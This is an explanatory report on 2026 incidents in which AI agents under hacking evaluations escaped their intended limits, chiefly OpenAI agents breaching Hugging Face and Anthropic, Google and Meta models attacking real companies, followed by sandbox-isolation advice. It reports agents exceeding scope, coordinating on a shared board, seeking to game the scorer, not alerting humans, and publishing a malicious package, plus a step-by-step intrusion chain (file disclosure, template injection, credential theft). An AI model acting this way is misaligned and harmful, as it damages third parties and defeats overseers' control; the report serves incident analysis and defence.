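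OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority. Within about three hours of the board's first message, more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages. Agents shared credentials and working exploits, assigned each other tasks, and passed on their notes when they were about to run out of budget. The isolation between sandboxes was supposed to make each agent start from nothing, but the board let an agent that arrived on 11 July use everything the others had learned.

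Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. An evaluator therefore can't count on agents to report each other, at least without giving them an obvious way to do so.

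These figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of them, and they say it made mistakes. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. The investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents or the events of 19 July, for which OpenAI is the main public source.

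### What the agents were looking for

In July OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions, and that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues found that this was only part of the motive. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the target program. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get such answers accepted.

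The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms this and reports that the extra effort did not improve their scores.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. This split is rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the attack "an elaborate cover up", which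 fits the most common main motive but leaves out the many agents that also sought solutions.

The attack could not have helped the agents. They found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and their test, and they already had flags that would have passed. A company designing a sandbox therefore can't predict which outside systems are at risk by working out what would actually be useful to an agent. Keeping solutions off the internet would not have removed the main motive either.

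Difficult tasks were an important cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700). Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board.

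Many of the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models never solved were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That share is higher than 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer also accepted flags obtained in other ways. According to the task instructions, any approach other than exploiting the intended vulnerability would fail, so an agent with an impossible task had no permitted way to succeed. OpenAI has since begun training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

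### Whether the incident was a rare confluence

OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also points out that the agents lacked the safeguards in its products. In a later test, using ChatGPT's production setup and instructions made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is some evidence that customers are unlikely to see the same behaviour. It is weaker evidence about future evaluations, where a company may remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

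The three conditions were not very unusual inside OpenAI, though. The company had trained the model to be persistent, ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Escapes from the sandbox had also become fairly regular. Agents reached the internet without permission in May and again in July, and on 19 July a different model continued from where earlier agents had stopped. But the scale of the attack on Hugging Face looks rare.

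OpenAI partly concedes this. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its summary, published the same day, says "should have". OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it, and on 27 June responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing and let the run continue.

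California sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims, and the number means little unless we know what counted as losing control. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which could be true even if there were 80 smaller incidents. If the number is roughly right, OpenAI had many more chances to notice the problem than its report describes. The state says the company refused to give it details of all the incidents it knew about.

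## Hugging Face in 2026: from a dataset file to control of clusters

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems by uploading a dataset. They had reached the internet through OpenAI's package mirror and were working from a container that a Modal customer had left open. Hugging Face's own machines fetched and processed the dataset, so the agents got in even though neither the mirror nor the container had a network route into Hugging Face's clusters. Less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of those machines, the agents controlled parts of several clusters.

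Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, basing it largely on logs it had recovered from the Modal container. OpenAI published its technical report in August. Hugging Face describes a single agent, while OpenAI describes many agents working at once and often repeating each other's steps. Some of the disagreements over times and methods probably arise because the companies are describing different agents.

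### What a dataset worker does

Hugging Face shows the first rows of many datasets on its website so visitors can view the data without downloading it. Background programs called workers prepare these previews. A worker fetches a dataset's files and configuration, uses a dataset loader to turn them into rows, and makes the rows available through a public service. In July 2026 the workers ran in pods in a production cluster and held passwords for the internal systems they used.

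The configuration tells the loader which files to open and how to decode them. The dataset's author writes it, so the loader carries out a stranger's instructions, much as Python does when it runs a stranger's program. The risk depends on what those instructions can make the loader do. A hostile author can do little with a loader that only reads rows from a text file in the same folder, but each extra feature gives the author more ways to misuse it.

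Hugging Face had already removed the most powerful feature, which let authors include a Python script that its datasets library ran to download and arrange their data. A script could handle almost any dataset, but loading the dataset meant running the author's code, as with a pickle file. Hugging Face first made users agree before the library would run a script, then dropped support for scripts in version 4.0 in July 2025. Most authors now supply data in a standard format with a short configuration.

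Formats that only describe data can still make a loader do dangerous things. HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, lets one file describe numbers stored in another. A laboratory can use this to add a description to a huge recording without copying it. Software that reads the description opens whatever file the description names. This is harmless on the laboratory's own computer, where the user could usually open the second file anyway, but on a hosting platform, the worker can open files that the dataset's author has no right to see.

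fsspec, a Python library for reading files from many kinds of storage, has a related feature. A small file can list where to find pieces of larger ones. To save repeating long addresses, the list can contain templates, which are pieces of text with blanks for the software to fill in. The template language, Jinja2, can also evaluate expressions, and unless the software restricts them, an expression can call Python's own functions. Filling in a blank then amounts to running a program. Security engineers call this server-side template injection.

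### File disclosure in the morning, code execution in the afternoon

To upload a dataset, the agents needed a Hugging Face account. Some tried to build software to pass the tests meant to stop automated sign-ups, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public evidence. Using existing users' access tokens was easier. OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset, checked that the tokens gave write access to the platform, and posted them on the agents' message board.

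Agents first tried server-side request forgery, asking a worker to fetch outside addresses, including that of the metadata service. The datasets library allowed only addresses on Hugging Face's own platform and rejected every attempt, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026). An agent then uploaded an HDF5 file that referred to files on the worker itself. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a worker opened those files and returned their contents as dataset rows. Forkast explains that the address filter checked only web requests, so it did not apply to opening local files.

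The files contained the worker's source code and its environment variables, including access tokens, cloud keys and a database password. Within half an hour, an agent had posted credentials from them on the message board. Agents in other evaluations repeated the technique. One of them found a separate memory error that made a worker return small pieces of neighbouring memory.

Delinea, which sells credential management software, considers the file disclosure more instructive than the code execution that followed. This is partly right, because agents could use some of the credentials from outside the cluster. One agent used a token from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Other credentials seem to have been much less useful without code running inside the cluster. The database password had leaked that morning, but according to Delinea, agents logged in to the database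 at 19:59, after taking over a node.

Agents used the template flaw to execute code. An agent first confirmed that the flaw would work, and at 16:07 agents ran their first confirmed command on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. Agents controlled the workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face, where the workers collected commands and uploaded results. Cutting the workers off from the rest of the internet would not have closed this channel, because a worker has to exchange data with Hugging Face to do its job.

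In its first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face described two ways the intruder got in by running code, "a remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. In the 27 July timeline, the first flaw disclosed files without running any code. Elastic, which sells security software, treats the timeline as a clarification, and OpenAI's report matches it on this point. The later version is probably right, since Hugging Face wrote the first notice within days of the intrusion, while it was still investigating.

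Refusing to run code supplied with datasets would close a remote-code loader, but it would not stop an HDF5 file that refers to another file. To stop that, the loader has to reject references to anything outside the dataset. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face addressed the template flaw by stopping its software from evaluating expressions in dataset configurations.

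### From one worker to other clusters

From a compromised worker, agents could query the node's metadata service and get the node role's credentials. Wiz had used the same route in 2024, from a pod that ran customers' models. Dataset workers are a separate service, so Hugging Face's repairs at the time may never have covered them. According to ZenML, the workers used the newer version of the metadata service, which Wiz had recommended, but pods can still reach that version unless its hop limit is low enough. After the 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face blocked the route for all its workloads.

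A node's credentials alone did not give agents control of the cluster. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used the template flaw to get a node's credentials, which the cluster accepted. The agent could then read the records of that node and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests to list more resources or read stored secrets.

Agents running OpenAI's internal model got further by using the permissions of other software on the node. Kubernetes lets a node request service account tokens for the pods it runs, because the kubelet has to supply those tokens. Agents requested tokens for the storage driver and received ones that were valid for 24 hours. The driver's service account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and admission control did not reject privileged ones. Agents therefore created a privileged pod with access to the node's files and became root on the node. (OpenAI describes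 a slightly different route, in which an agent entered a privileged workload and reached the node from there.)

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) dates root access to 19:53 and says it spread to 11 nodes. OpenAI gives the number of nodes as "at least one", which is consistent with 11 but much less specific. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, adds that the agents' programs on these nodes could restart themselves, so deleting the pods alone would not have removed them.

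At 20:23, agents read one stored object that contained 136 production keys. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that the cluster decrypts a secret for any caller with permission to read it, and the agents had that permission. Encrypting the cluster's storage therefore would not have protected the keys. Hugging Face traces everything the intruder did afterwards to this read.

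One of the keys gave access to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which connects approved machines to its internal systems. Hugging Face had issued the key for automated build jobs, and anyone who held it could add a new machine. Agents first used it at 21:23. By the end of the intrusion they had added machines 181 times, mostly from the Modal container, which until then had no route into the internal network.

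Another key belonged to an internal connector, a service that gives Hugging Face's staff or software access to the company's clusters. The connector used the same credential for many clusters, and that credential gave full administrator access to each of them. The connector would also give any client a list of the about 54 destinations it served. Intelliway says that agents reached the connector at 22:43, and Delinea reports that they had administrator access to two clusters within one second. Dividing work among clusters usually confines a break-in to one of them, but a shared administrator credential removes most of that protection.

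The table lists the boundaries in roughly the order agents crossed them.

| Boundary | Why it failed | What agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| Between a dataset and the worker's own files | The loader followed references to local files, which the address filter did not check | The worker's source code, tokens, cloud keys and a database password |
| Between a dataset's configuration and running code | The loader evaluated unrestricted template expressions | Commands on 41 workers |
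| Between a pod and its node's identity | Pods could query the metadata service | The node role's credentials |
| Between a node and the rest of its cluster | The storage driver's service account could create pods anywhere | The ability to create pods |
| Between a pod and its node | Admission control did not reject privileged pods | Root access to as many as 11 nodes |
| Between one service's secrets and another's | One stored object held 136 keys | Keys to the VPN, the connector and other services |
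| Between the internet and the internal network | The VPN key was enough to add a machine | Access to internal build systems and a route to source code |
| Between one cluster and another | The connector used one administrator credential for many clusters | A list of about 54 destinations, and administrator access to several clusters |

Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about how far the last step went. Delinea, summarising Hugging Face's account, says agents reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI reports that an agent used administrator-level access to list the contents of one cluster, and that new pods were created in two others. Hugging Face can check the access records of all its clusters, so its count is more likely to be complete.

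They also seem to measure the 13 hours differently. Delinea says an agent ran a command to read a worker's service account token at 10:10, almost six hours before the first command in OpenAI's log, at 16:07. The agents took about 12 and a half hours to reach the connector if they started at 10:10, which fits Hatagale's figure of about 13, but only six and a half if they started at 16:07. Counted from 16:07, OpenAI's limit of 13 hours covers the early hours of 12 July, when agents created pods in other clusters. OpenAI calls the 16:07 command the first confirmed one, so its log may be missing an earlier command.

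OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". That description seems generous to Hugging Face's defences, because several boundaries failed through common configuration mistakes. trackr.live points out that, after getting in, the agents rarely needed another software vulnerability. They mostly used credentials that services were designed to accept and permissions administrators had already granted. Delinea thinks a human attacker could have taken the decisive steps too. The agents' advantage was being able to try thousands of possibilities over a weekend until they found a combination that worked.

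### The address filter, cloud permissions and other defences that held

The address filter blocked the attack it was meant to stop. Without the filter, agents could probably have obtained the node's credentials by asking the worker to fetch the metadata service's address, and would not have needed to run any code. Instead, they had to look for another flaw, and got the credentials only once they could run commands on a worker.

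The node role's permissions in the cloud account were narrow enough to prevent serious damage. The role could not change anything the agents tried to change, and the cloud provider also refused 84 operations involving stored credentials and cluster keys. Agents sent the most destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether an action would be allowed without performing it. Hatagale calls this "deliberate restraint", although the agents may only have been finding out what they could do. The provider refused the dry runs, so the policy would have blocked the real requests too.

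Agents also failed to connect to the production database behind Hugging Face's main website. The database accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses, and the agents' attempts, which began on the morning of 12 July, timed out. OpenAI reports that agents obtained credentials for a production database that afternoon. If the credentials were for this database, the network rules protected it even after agents had them.

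The agents' attempt to change Hugging Face's software went further before it failed. Late on 12 July they created a token that gave them write access to some of the company's private source code repositories. The next day an agent changed one repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main version of the code. The pull request started the repository's automated build and test system, and the agents got that system to send a signal over the network. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release or a production system.

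The unmerged change could not affect Hugging Face's users, but the build system had already acted on it. Reviewing changes before merging them is therefore not enough if the build system runs them first. According to trackr.live and Delinea, Hugging Face's rules about what the build system could execute stopped the agents from altering the build scripts, a change that could have exposed more credentials.

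Delinea points out that the controls that held did not depend on anyone noticing the attack. This was fortunate because Hugging Face's staff took some time to respond.

### What the agents took and what Hugging Face found clean

Most of what agents took was useful for gaining further access. Besides the 136 keys, OpenAI lists credentials for several cloud environments and the company's messaging platform, as well as dozens of keys for outside services. Agents downloaded four private source code repositories and read an internal storage area. They also searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their evaluation, according to Swarm traces.

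The internal database that agents entered held records for the dataset service. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed it or copied it in bulk. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on that service, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes.

According to the same timeline, the customer content was limited to five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. OpenAI's report says that agents copied a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset. They also downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. The archive and the file were probably among the five datasets, although neither company matches the files to the datasets.

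The accounts also disagree about the larger file. Agents had stolen one of Hugging Face's signing keys and used it to forge identity tokens. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw the tokens used only to read the intruder's own private datasets. OpenAI says an agent used one to download the 731-megabyte file from a user's account. OpenAI's account is later and more specific, so the forged tokens probably exposed at least one user's file.

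In its 16 July notice, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces, it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". OpenAI says that agents reused a public dataset repository to store private data, which would be a small exception if the repository belonged to someone else. But nobody has reported that agents altered a model or dataset in a way that would harm its users.

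Agents also put encrypted copies of stolen cluster secrets in public places, where agents in other evaluations could download and decrypt them. Hugging Face later recovered the encryption key from the agents' logs, so others might have been able to find it too. Shutting down OpenAI's models could not make the secrets safe again, so Hugging Face had to replace them.

### Why the alert did not bring a quick response

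Hugging Face's AI-based security system detected the attack by combining signals from several monitoring tools. But it failed to rate the alert as critical or call the on-call team, "costing precious time in the response", as the company put it. Hatagale describes this as a failure of escalation, which seems right. OpenAI's responders had made a similar mistake on 27 June.

The attack was busiest on Saturday 11 July, which made a slow response more damaging. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 recovered actions that day, about 44% of the total. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

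Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, including preparations outside its systems. By Delinea's count, only 271 of these, or 1.5%, belonged to the important stages, in which agents moved through the internal systems. Most of the others failed or led nowhere. A monitoring system that rates each action separately could easily rate most of them as minor, so monitoring also has to detect when actions form one attack. Hugging Face's system did detect this, but did not treat the result as urgent.

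Responders identified the software that processed dataset configurations as the way in, shut it down, and cut the intruder's access to the internal network. This was probably more effective than trying to block the agents' communications, because the agents could switch between many public services when one stopped working. Swarm traces also reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, so asking an intruding agent to stop may not help much.

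To find out what the agents had taken, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. With the model's help, investigators decoded data that an earlier automated scan had missed and found about four times as many secrets, so replacing only the credentials from the first scan would have left roughly three-quarters of the known stolen ones in use. Hugging Face replaced all the credentials used by its infrastructure, including those for clusters the agents had never entered.

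## Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026: tests connected to the real internet

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic checked whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests it believed were isolated. Some had, and had broken into real organisations' systems. The test network was already connected to the internet, so they did not have to get past a package mirror as OpenAI's agents had. Meta, OpenAI and Google later confirmed similar incidents. All of them happened in environments run by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers.

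### The four Anthropic incidents

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, and on 9 September added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis of the models' behaviour. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

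The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a bug in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. It also found a way onto the internet and a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

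Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

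Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It used credentials it found in the test to get internet access, then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

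The last model was an internal research model whose target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet, and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. The next day, it identified three incidents in a search of 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The search missed some runs with internet access, including the one from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

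The January model and the research model used the same route to the internet. June 2026 appears as the current date in the research model's reasoning, so the route was apparently open for about five months.

### How the models treated signs that the internet was real

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The models had been given false information, and they said they believed the real systems were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real, which it calls biased reasoning. It also found them reckless, meaning they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

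The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified the system as real in only about 1% of its actions. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

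Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the registry was real. The model said the registry might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It left the registry alone only when a message said outright that the host was on the public internet. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore seems to explain less of its behaviour than Anthropic first thought.

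The other models were misled in different ways. The research model tested the internet at length and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but mostly treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Correcting the statement about internet access might therefore have helped with two of the models and done little for the other two.

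Opus 4.7 responded more to statements about permission. In replays, it acted against the real website about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

Anthropic now recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. This is sensible because the instruction still applies if a misconfigured network gives the model access. The instruction may not be enough over many turns, though. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three more turns followed it. These replays started after the model had already gone wrong, so an instruction given at the beginning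 might work better.

Giving models a way to stop also seems useful. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The model's original decision to leave the real company alone, made without that option, looks partly like luck. In replays from the point where it had backed off, the model did so again only 5.5% of the time, although each replay covered no more than ten actions.

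Anthropic used AI models to grade many of these results, and it trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages. The replays also cannot reproduce the original environments exactly.

### What Google and Meta confirmed

Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the test's made-up target shared its name with a real company. Gemini broke into one protected system by guessing passwords and logged in to the other two with credentials exposed in a public repository. It reportedly stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information from them.

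Irregular says it notified all the relevant AI developers in late July. Google's confirmation came about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal reported the incidents.

Meta said in early August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) carries a Reuters report that cites The Information as saying the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the company's internal environment. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta promised a report once its investigation was complete.

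Misconfigured tests gave the models internet access, so they did not have to escape a sandbox to reach the companies, but they still had to hack into them. Meta blamed the test setup in a statement included in ABC News's story, although the story opens by saying that Meta's model "accessed the internet on its own", which could suggest that it broke out. Irregular told Reuters that there was no "sandbox escape" and that the fault was the one Anthropic had already disclosed. It confirmed to Sabin that the same fault caused the Google incidents. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar break-in by its own models at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

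Responsibility for the open connection is less clear. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says access was "unintentionally made available" in these cases, but argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. In Anthropic's case, one company wrote instructions saying there was no internet access while the other ran a network that had it, and apparently nobody compared the two.

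Irregular also says the problem came from a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of the three incidents it disclosed in July involved a different scenario. Irregular may mean only the scenario whose fictional company shared a name with a real domain. Anthropic is probably right about its own models, because its account is more specific and draws on its own transcripts. If so, disabling one scenario would have left the others connected to the internet.

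### Checking the network before a run

The most direct check is to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Just before the run, a small program requests several outside addresses that the evaluator controls, and every request should fail. The program needs to try IP addresses as well as domain names, because a machine that cannot look up names may still be connected. The evaluator should also confirm that the program succeeds on a machine with internet access, since a broken program could make an open network look closed.

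A connection test is a much better way to find an open connection than reading transcripts afterwards. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, someone reading 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). A test can find the fault on the first run, because the connection is open whether or not the model uses it.

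The test has to cover more than the agent's own container. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, but the other three Claude models got online through target machines or with credentials they found. A test that ran only from the agent's container might well have passed in those cases.

Simulated targets also need names and addresses that cannot belong to anyone else. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register. They also set aside ranges of private addresses that the public internet does not carry. If a target has a private address, the addresses next to it are private too, so a model that scans them will not find another company's machines.

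A reserved web address would not have been enough for Opus 4.7, because the model searched for the company by name. The evaluator could also choose a very unusual company name and register the obvious web addresses for it. The table applies these measures to the four Anthropic incidents.

| Model | Route to the internet | Where a connection test needed to run | Naming or addressing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
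| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Through target machines | On the targets | Private addresses for the targets |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Directly from its container | In the agent's container | An unusual company name, with matching web addresses owned by the evaluator |
| Claude Mythos 5 | With credentials found in the test | On every machine those credentials opened | A simulated package registry, with the package name already taken on the real one |
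| Internal research model | Through target machines | On the targets | Private addresses for the targets |

The main argument against reserved names is that they make a test less realistic. A ".test" address may lead a model to act as if nothing it does matters, and so to behave differently from how it would in a real attack. Reserved names would have made these tests only slightly less realistic, because the models had already been told that they were in a simulation.

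A failed check should stop the run automatically. The safest rule is for the test software to start the agent only after every connection attempt has failed, and to treat a missing result as a failed check. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, so staff could easily put off dealing with a warning that didn't stop the run. The software should also repeat the check during the run, because Anthropic's four models were active for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, long enough for machines to shut down or their settings to change.

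### What the companies changed

Anthropic has adopted the clearest version of these checks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, says that hacking tests should by default connect only to the model itself, and that evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. A new classifier watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

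Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to the same rules on isolation if they use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should also monitor runs continuously, confirm that each task is solvable, and have the model, under close supervision, look for ways out of the sandbox before testing begins. This search could reveal indirect routes that a fixed list of connection attempts would miss.

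Irregular disabled the affected test and says it has fixed the faults and added safeguards. It plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run, because people keep registering new domains. Rechecking is weaker than using a reserved name, since someone could register a matching domain after the check. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of its fixes. Google said only that its testing partner had changed its processes.

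Test software can also make the intended level of access explicit. METR's documentation for its evaluation tool Hawk describes a strict isolation setting that requires the evaluator to list the outside hosts a sandbox may reach or deliberately allow all of them. Such a setting could prevent the kind of misunderstanding Anthropic describes, although the evaluator would still need to test that it works.

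These connection checks don't help when an evaluator wants the agent to be online. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a hacking test that began on 25 July. It told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI later identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the test's limits. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic now plans to work with evaluators to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted scope.

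## Limiting what a compromised workload can run and reach

A connection test shows that a network is closed when a run begins, but an agent may open a new route later. A more cautious operator assumes that hostile code already controls everything inside the sandbox, and limits what that code can run and which systems it can reach. Abdollahi and colleagues make this assumption in their design, Airlock, trusting neither the agent nor the kernel of the virtual machine it runs in.

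### The cost of a separate kernel

MicroVMs and gVisor both keep most Linux kernel flaws out of an intruder's reach, but they slow work down in different ways.

A microVM takes time to start. In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could start a customer's program in under 125 milliseconds, and that one host could create up to 150 microVMs per second. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents, gives boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Its developers chose Firecracker as the strongest isolation option that starts fast enough to give every job its own machine.

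*Sandlock* (2026) argues that microVMs, and even containers, can be excessive for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. A 125-millisecond boot would take up 71% of that command's total time (125/175), but would hardly matter for an agent that works for ten hours.

Memory can be a bigger problem. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports running 512 ordinary containers on a machine with 2 TB of memory. Each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, and together they needed about 5% of the machine's memory. Firecracker's own overhead is less than 5 MB per microVM, so running 512 microVMs instead would add less than 2.6 GB. But each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel and may not release memory it has stopped using. In *TenonAgent* (2026), tests on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of memory found that a simple scheduler completed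 only 20% to 70% of attempts because the microVMs ran out of memory. TenonAgent's scheduler did better by reclaiming memory from microVMs whose agents were waiting for the model's next reply.

gVisor slows down system calls, network traffic and file operations, while calculations run at full speed. gVisor's *Production guide* names databases and load balancers among the programs that suffer. Current figures are hard to find. The measurements in gVisor's *Performance Guide* are about six years old and predate its much faster default way of intercepting system calls, as a developer explained in a mailing-list thread, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026). The user who started the thread had measured gVisor as five to six times faster than an ordinary container at disk access, which the developer thought must be a mistake. An operator probably has to measure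 their own workload.

Many cloud nodes are themselves virtual machines, and running one virtual machine inside another adds further overhead. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, its ordinary mode often performs better on such nodes than its hardware-virtualisation mode. An operator who wants fast microVMs may therefore have to rent whole physical machines.

A microVM also depends on the host beneath it. According to Firecracker's documentation, customers can safely share a Linux host only if it is well configured. Trail of Bits recommends a Linux distribution that delivers updates quickly, a fresh environment for each use and a limit on how long an agent can work. In Trail of Bits' QEMU test, the model also found a vulnerable print service on the host that it could reach over the network, but a separate access-control program on the host stopped that attack.

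### What GPUs rule out

Most agents under evaluation don't need a GPU in their sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere. Hosting platforms often do, and having one makes both kinds of isolation more limited.

gVisor passes approved requests from the sandbox to NVIDIA's driver on the host. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, this costs almost no speed, but an attacker can still exploit a driver flaw through any request that gVisor passes on. It supports only certain GPUs and driver versions. Its developers urge operators to update drivers promptly, though an operator may have to wait for gVisor to support the repaired version.

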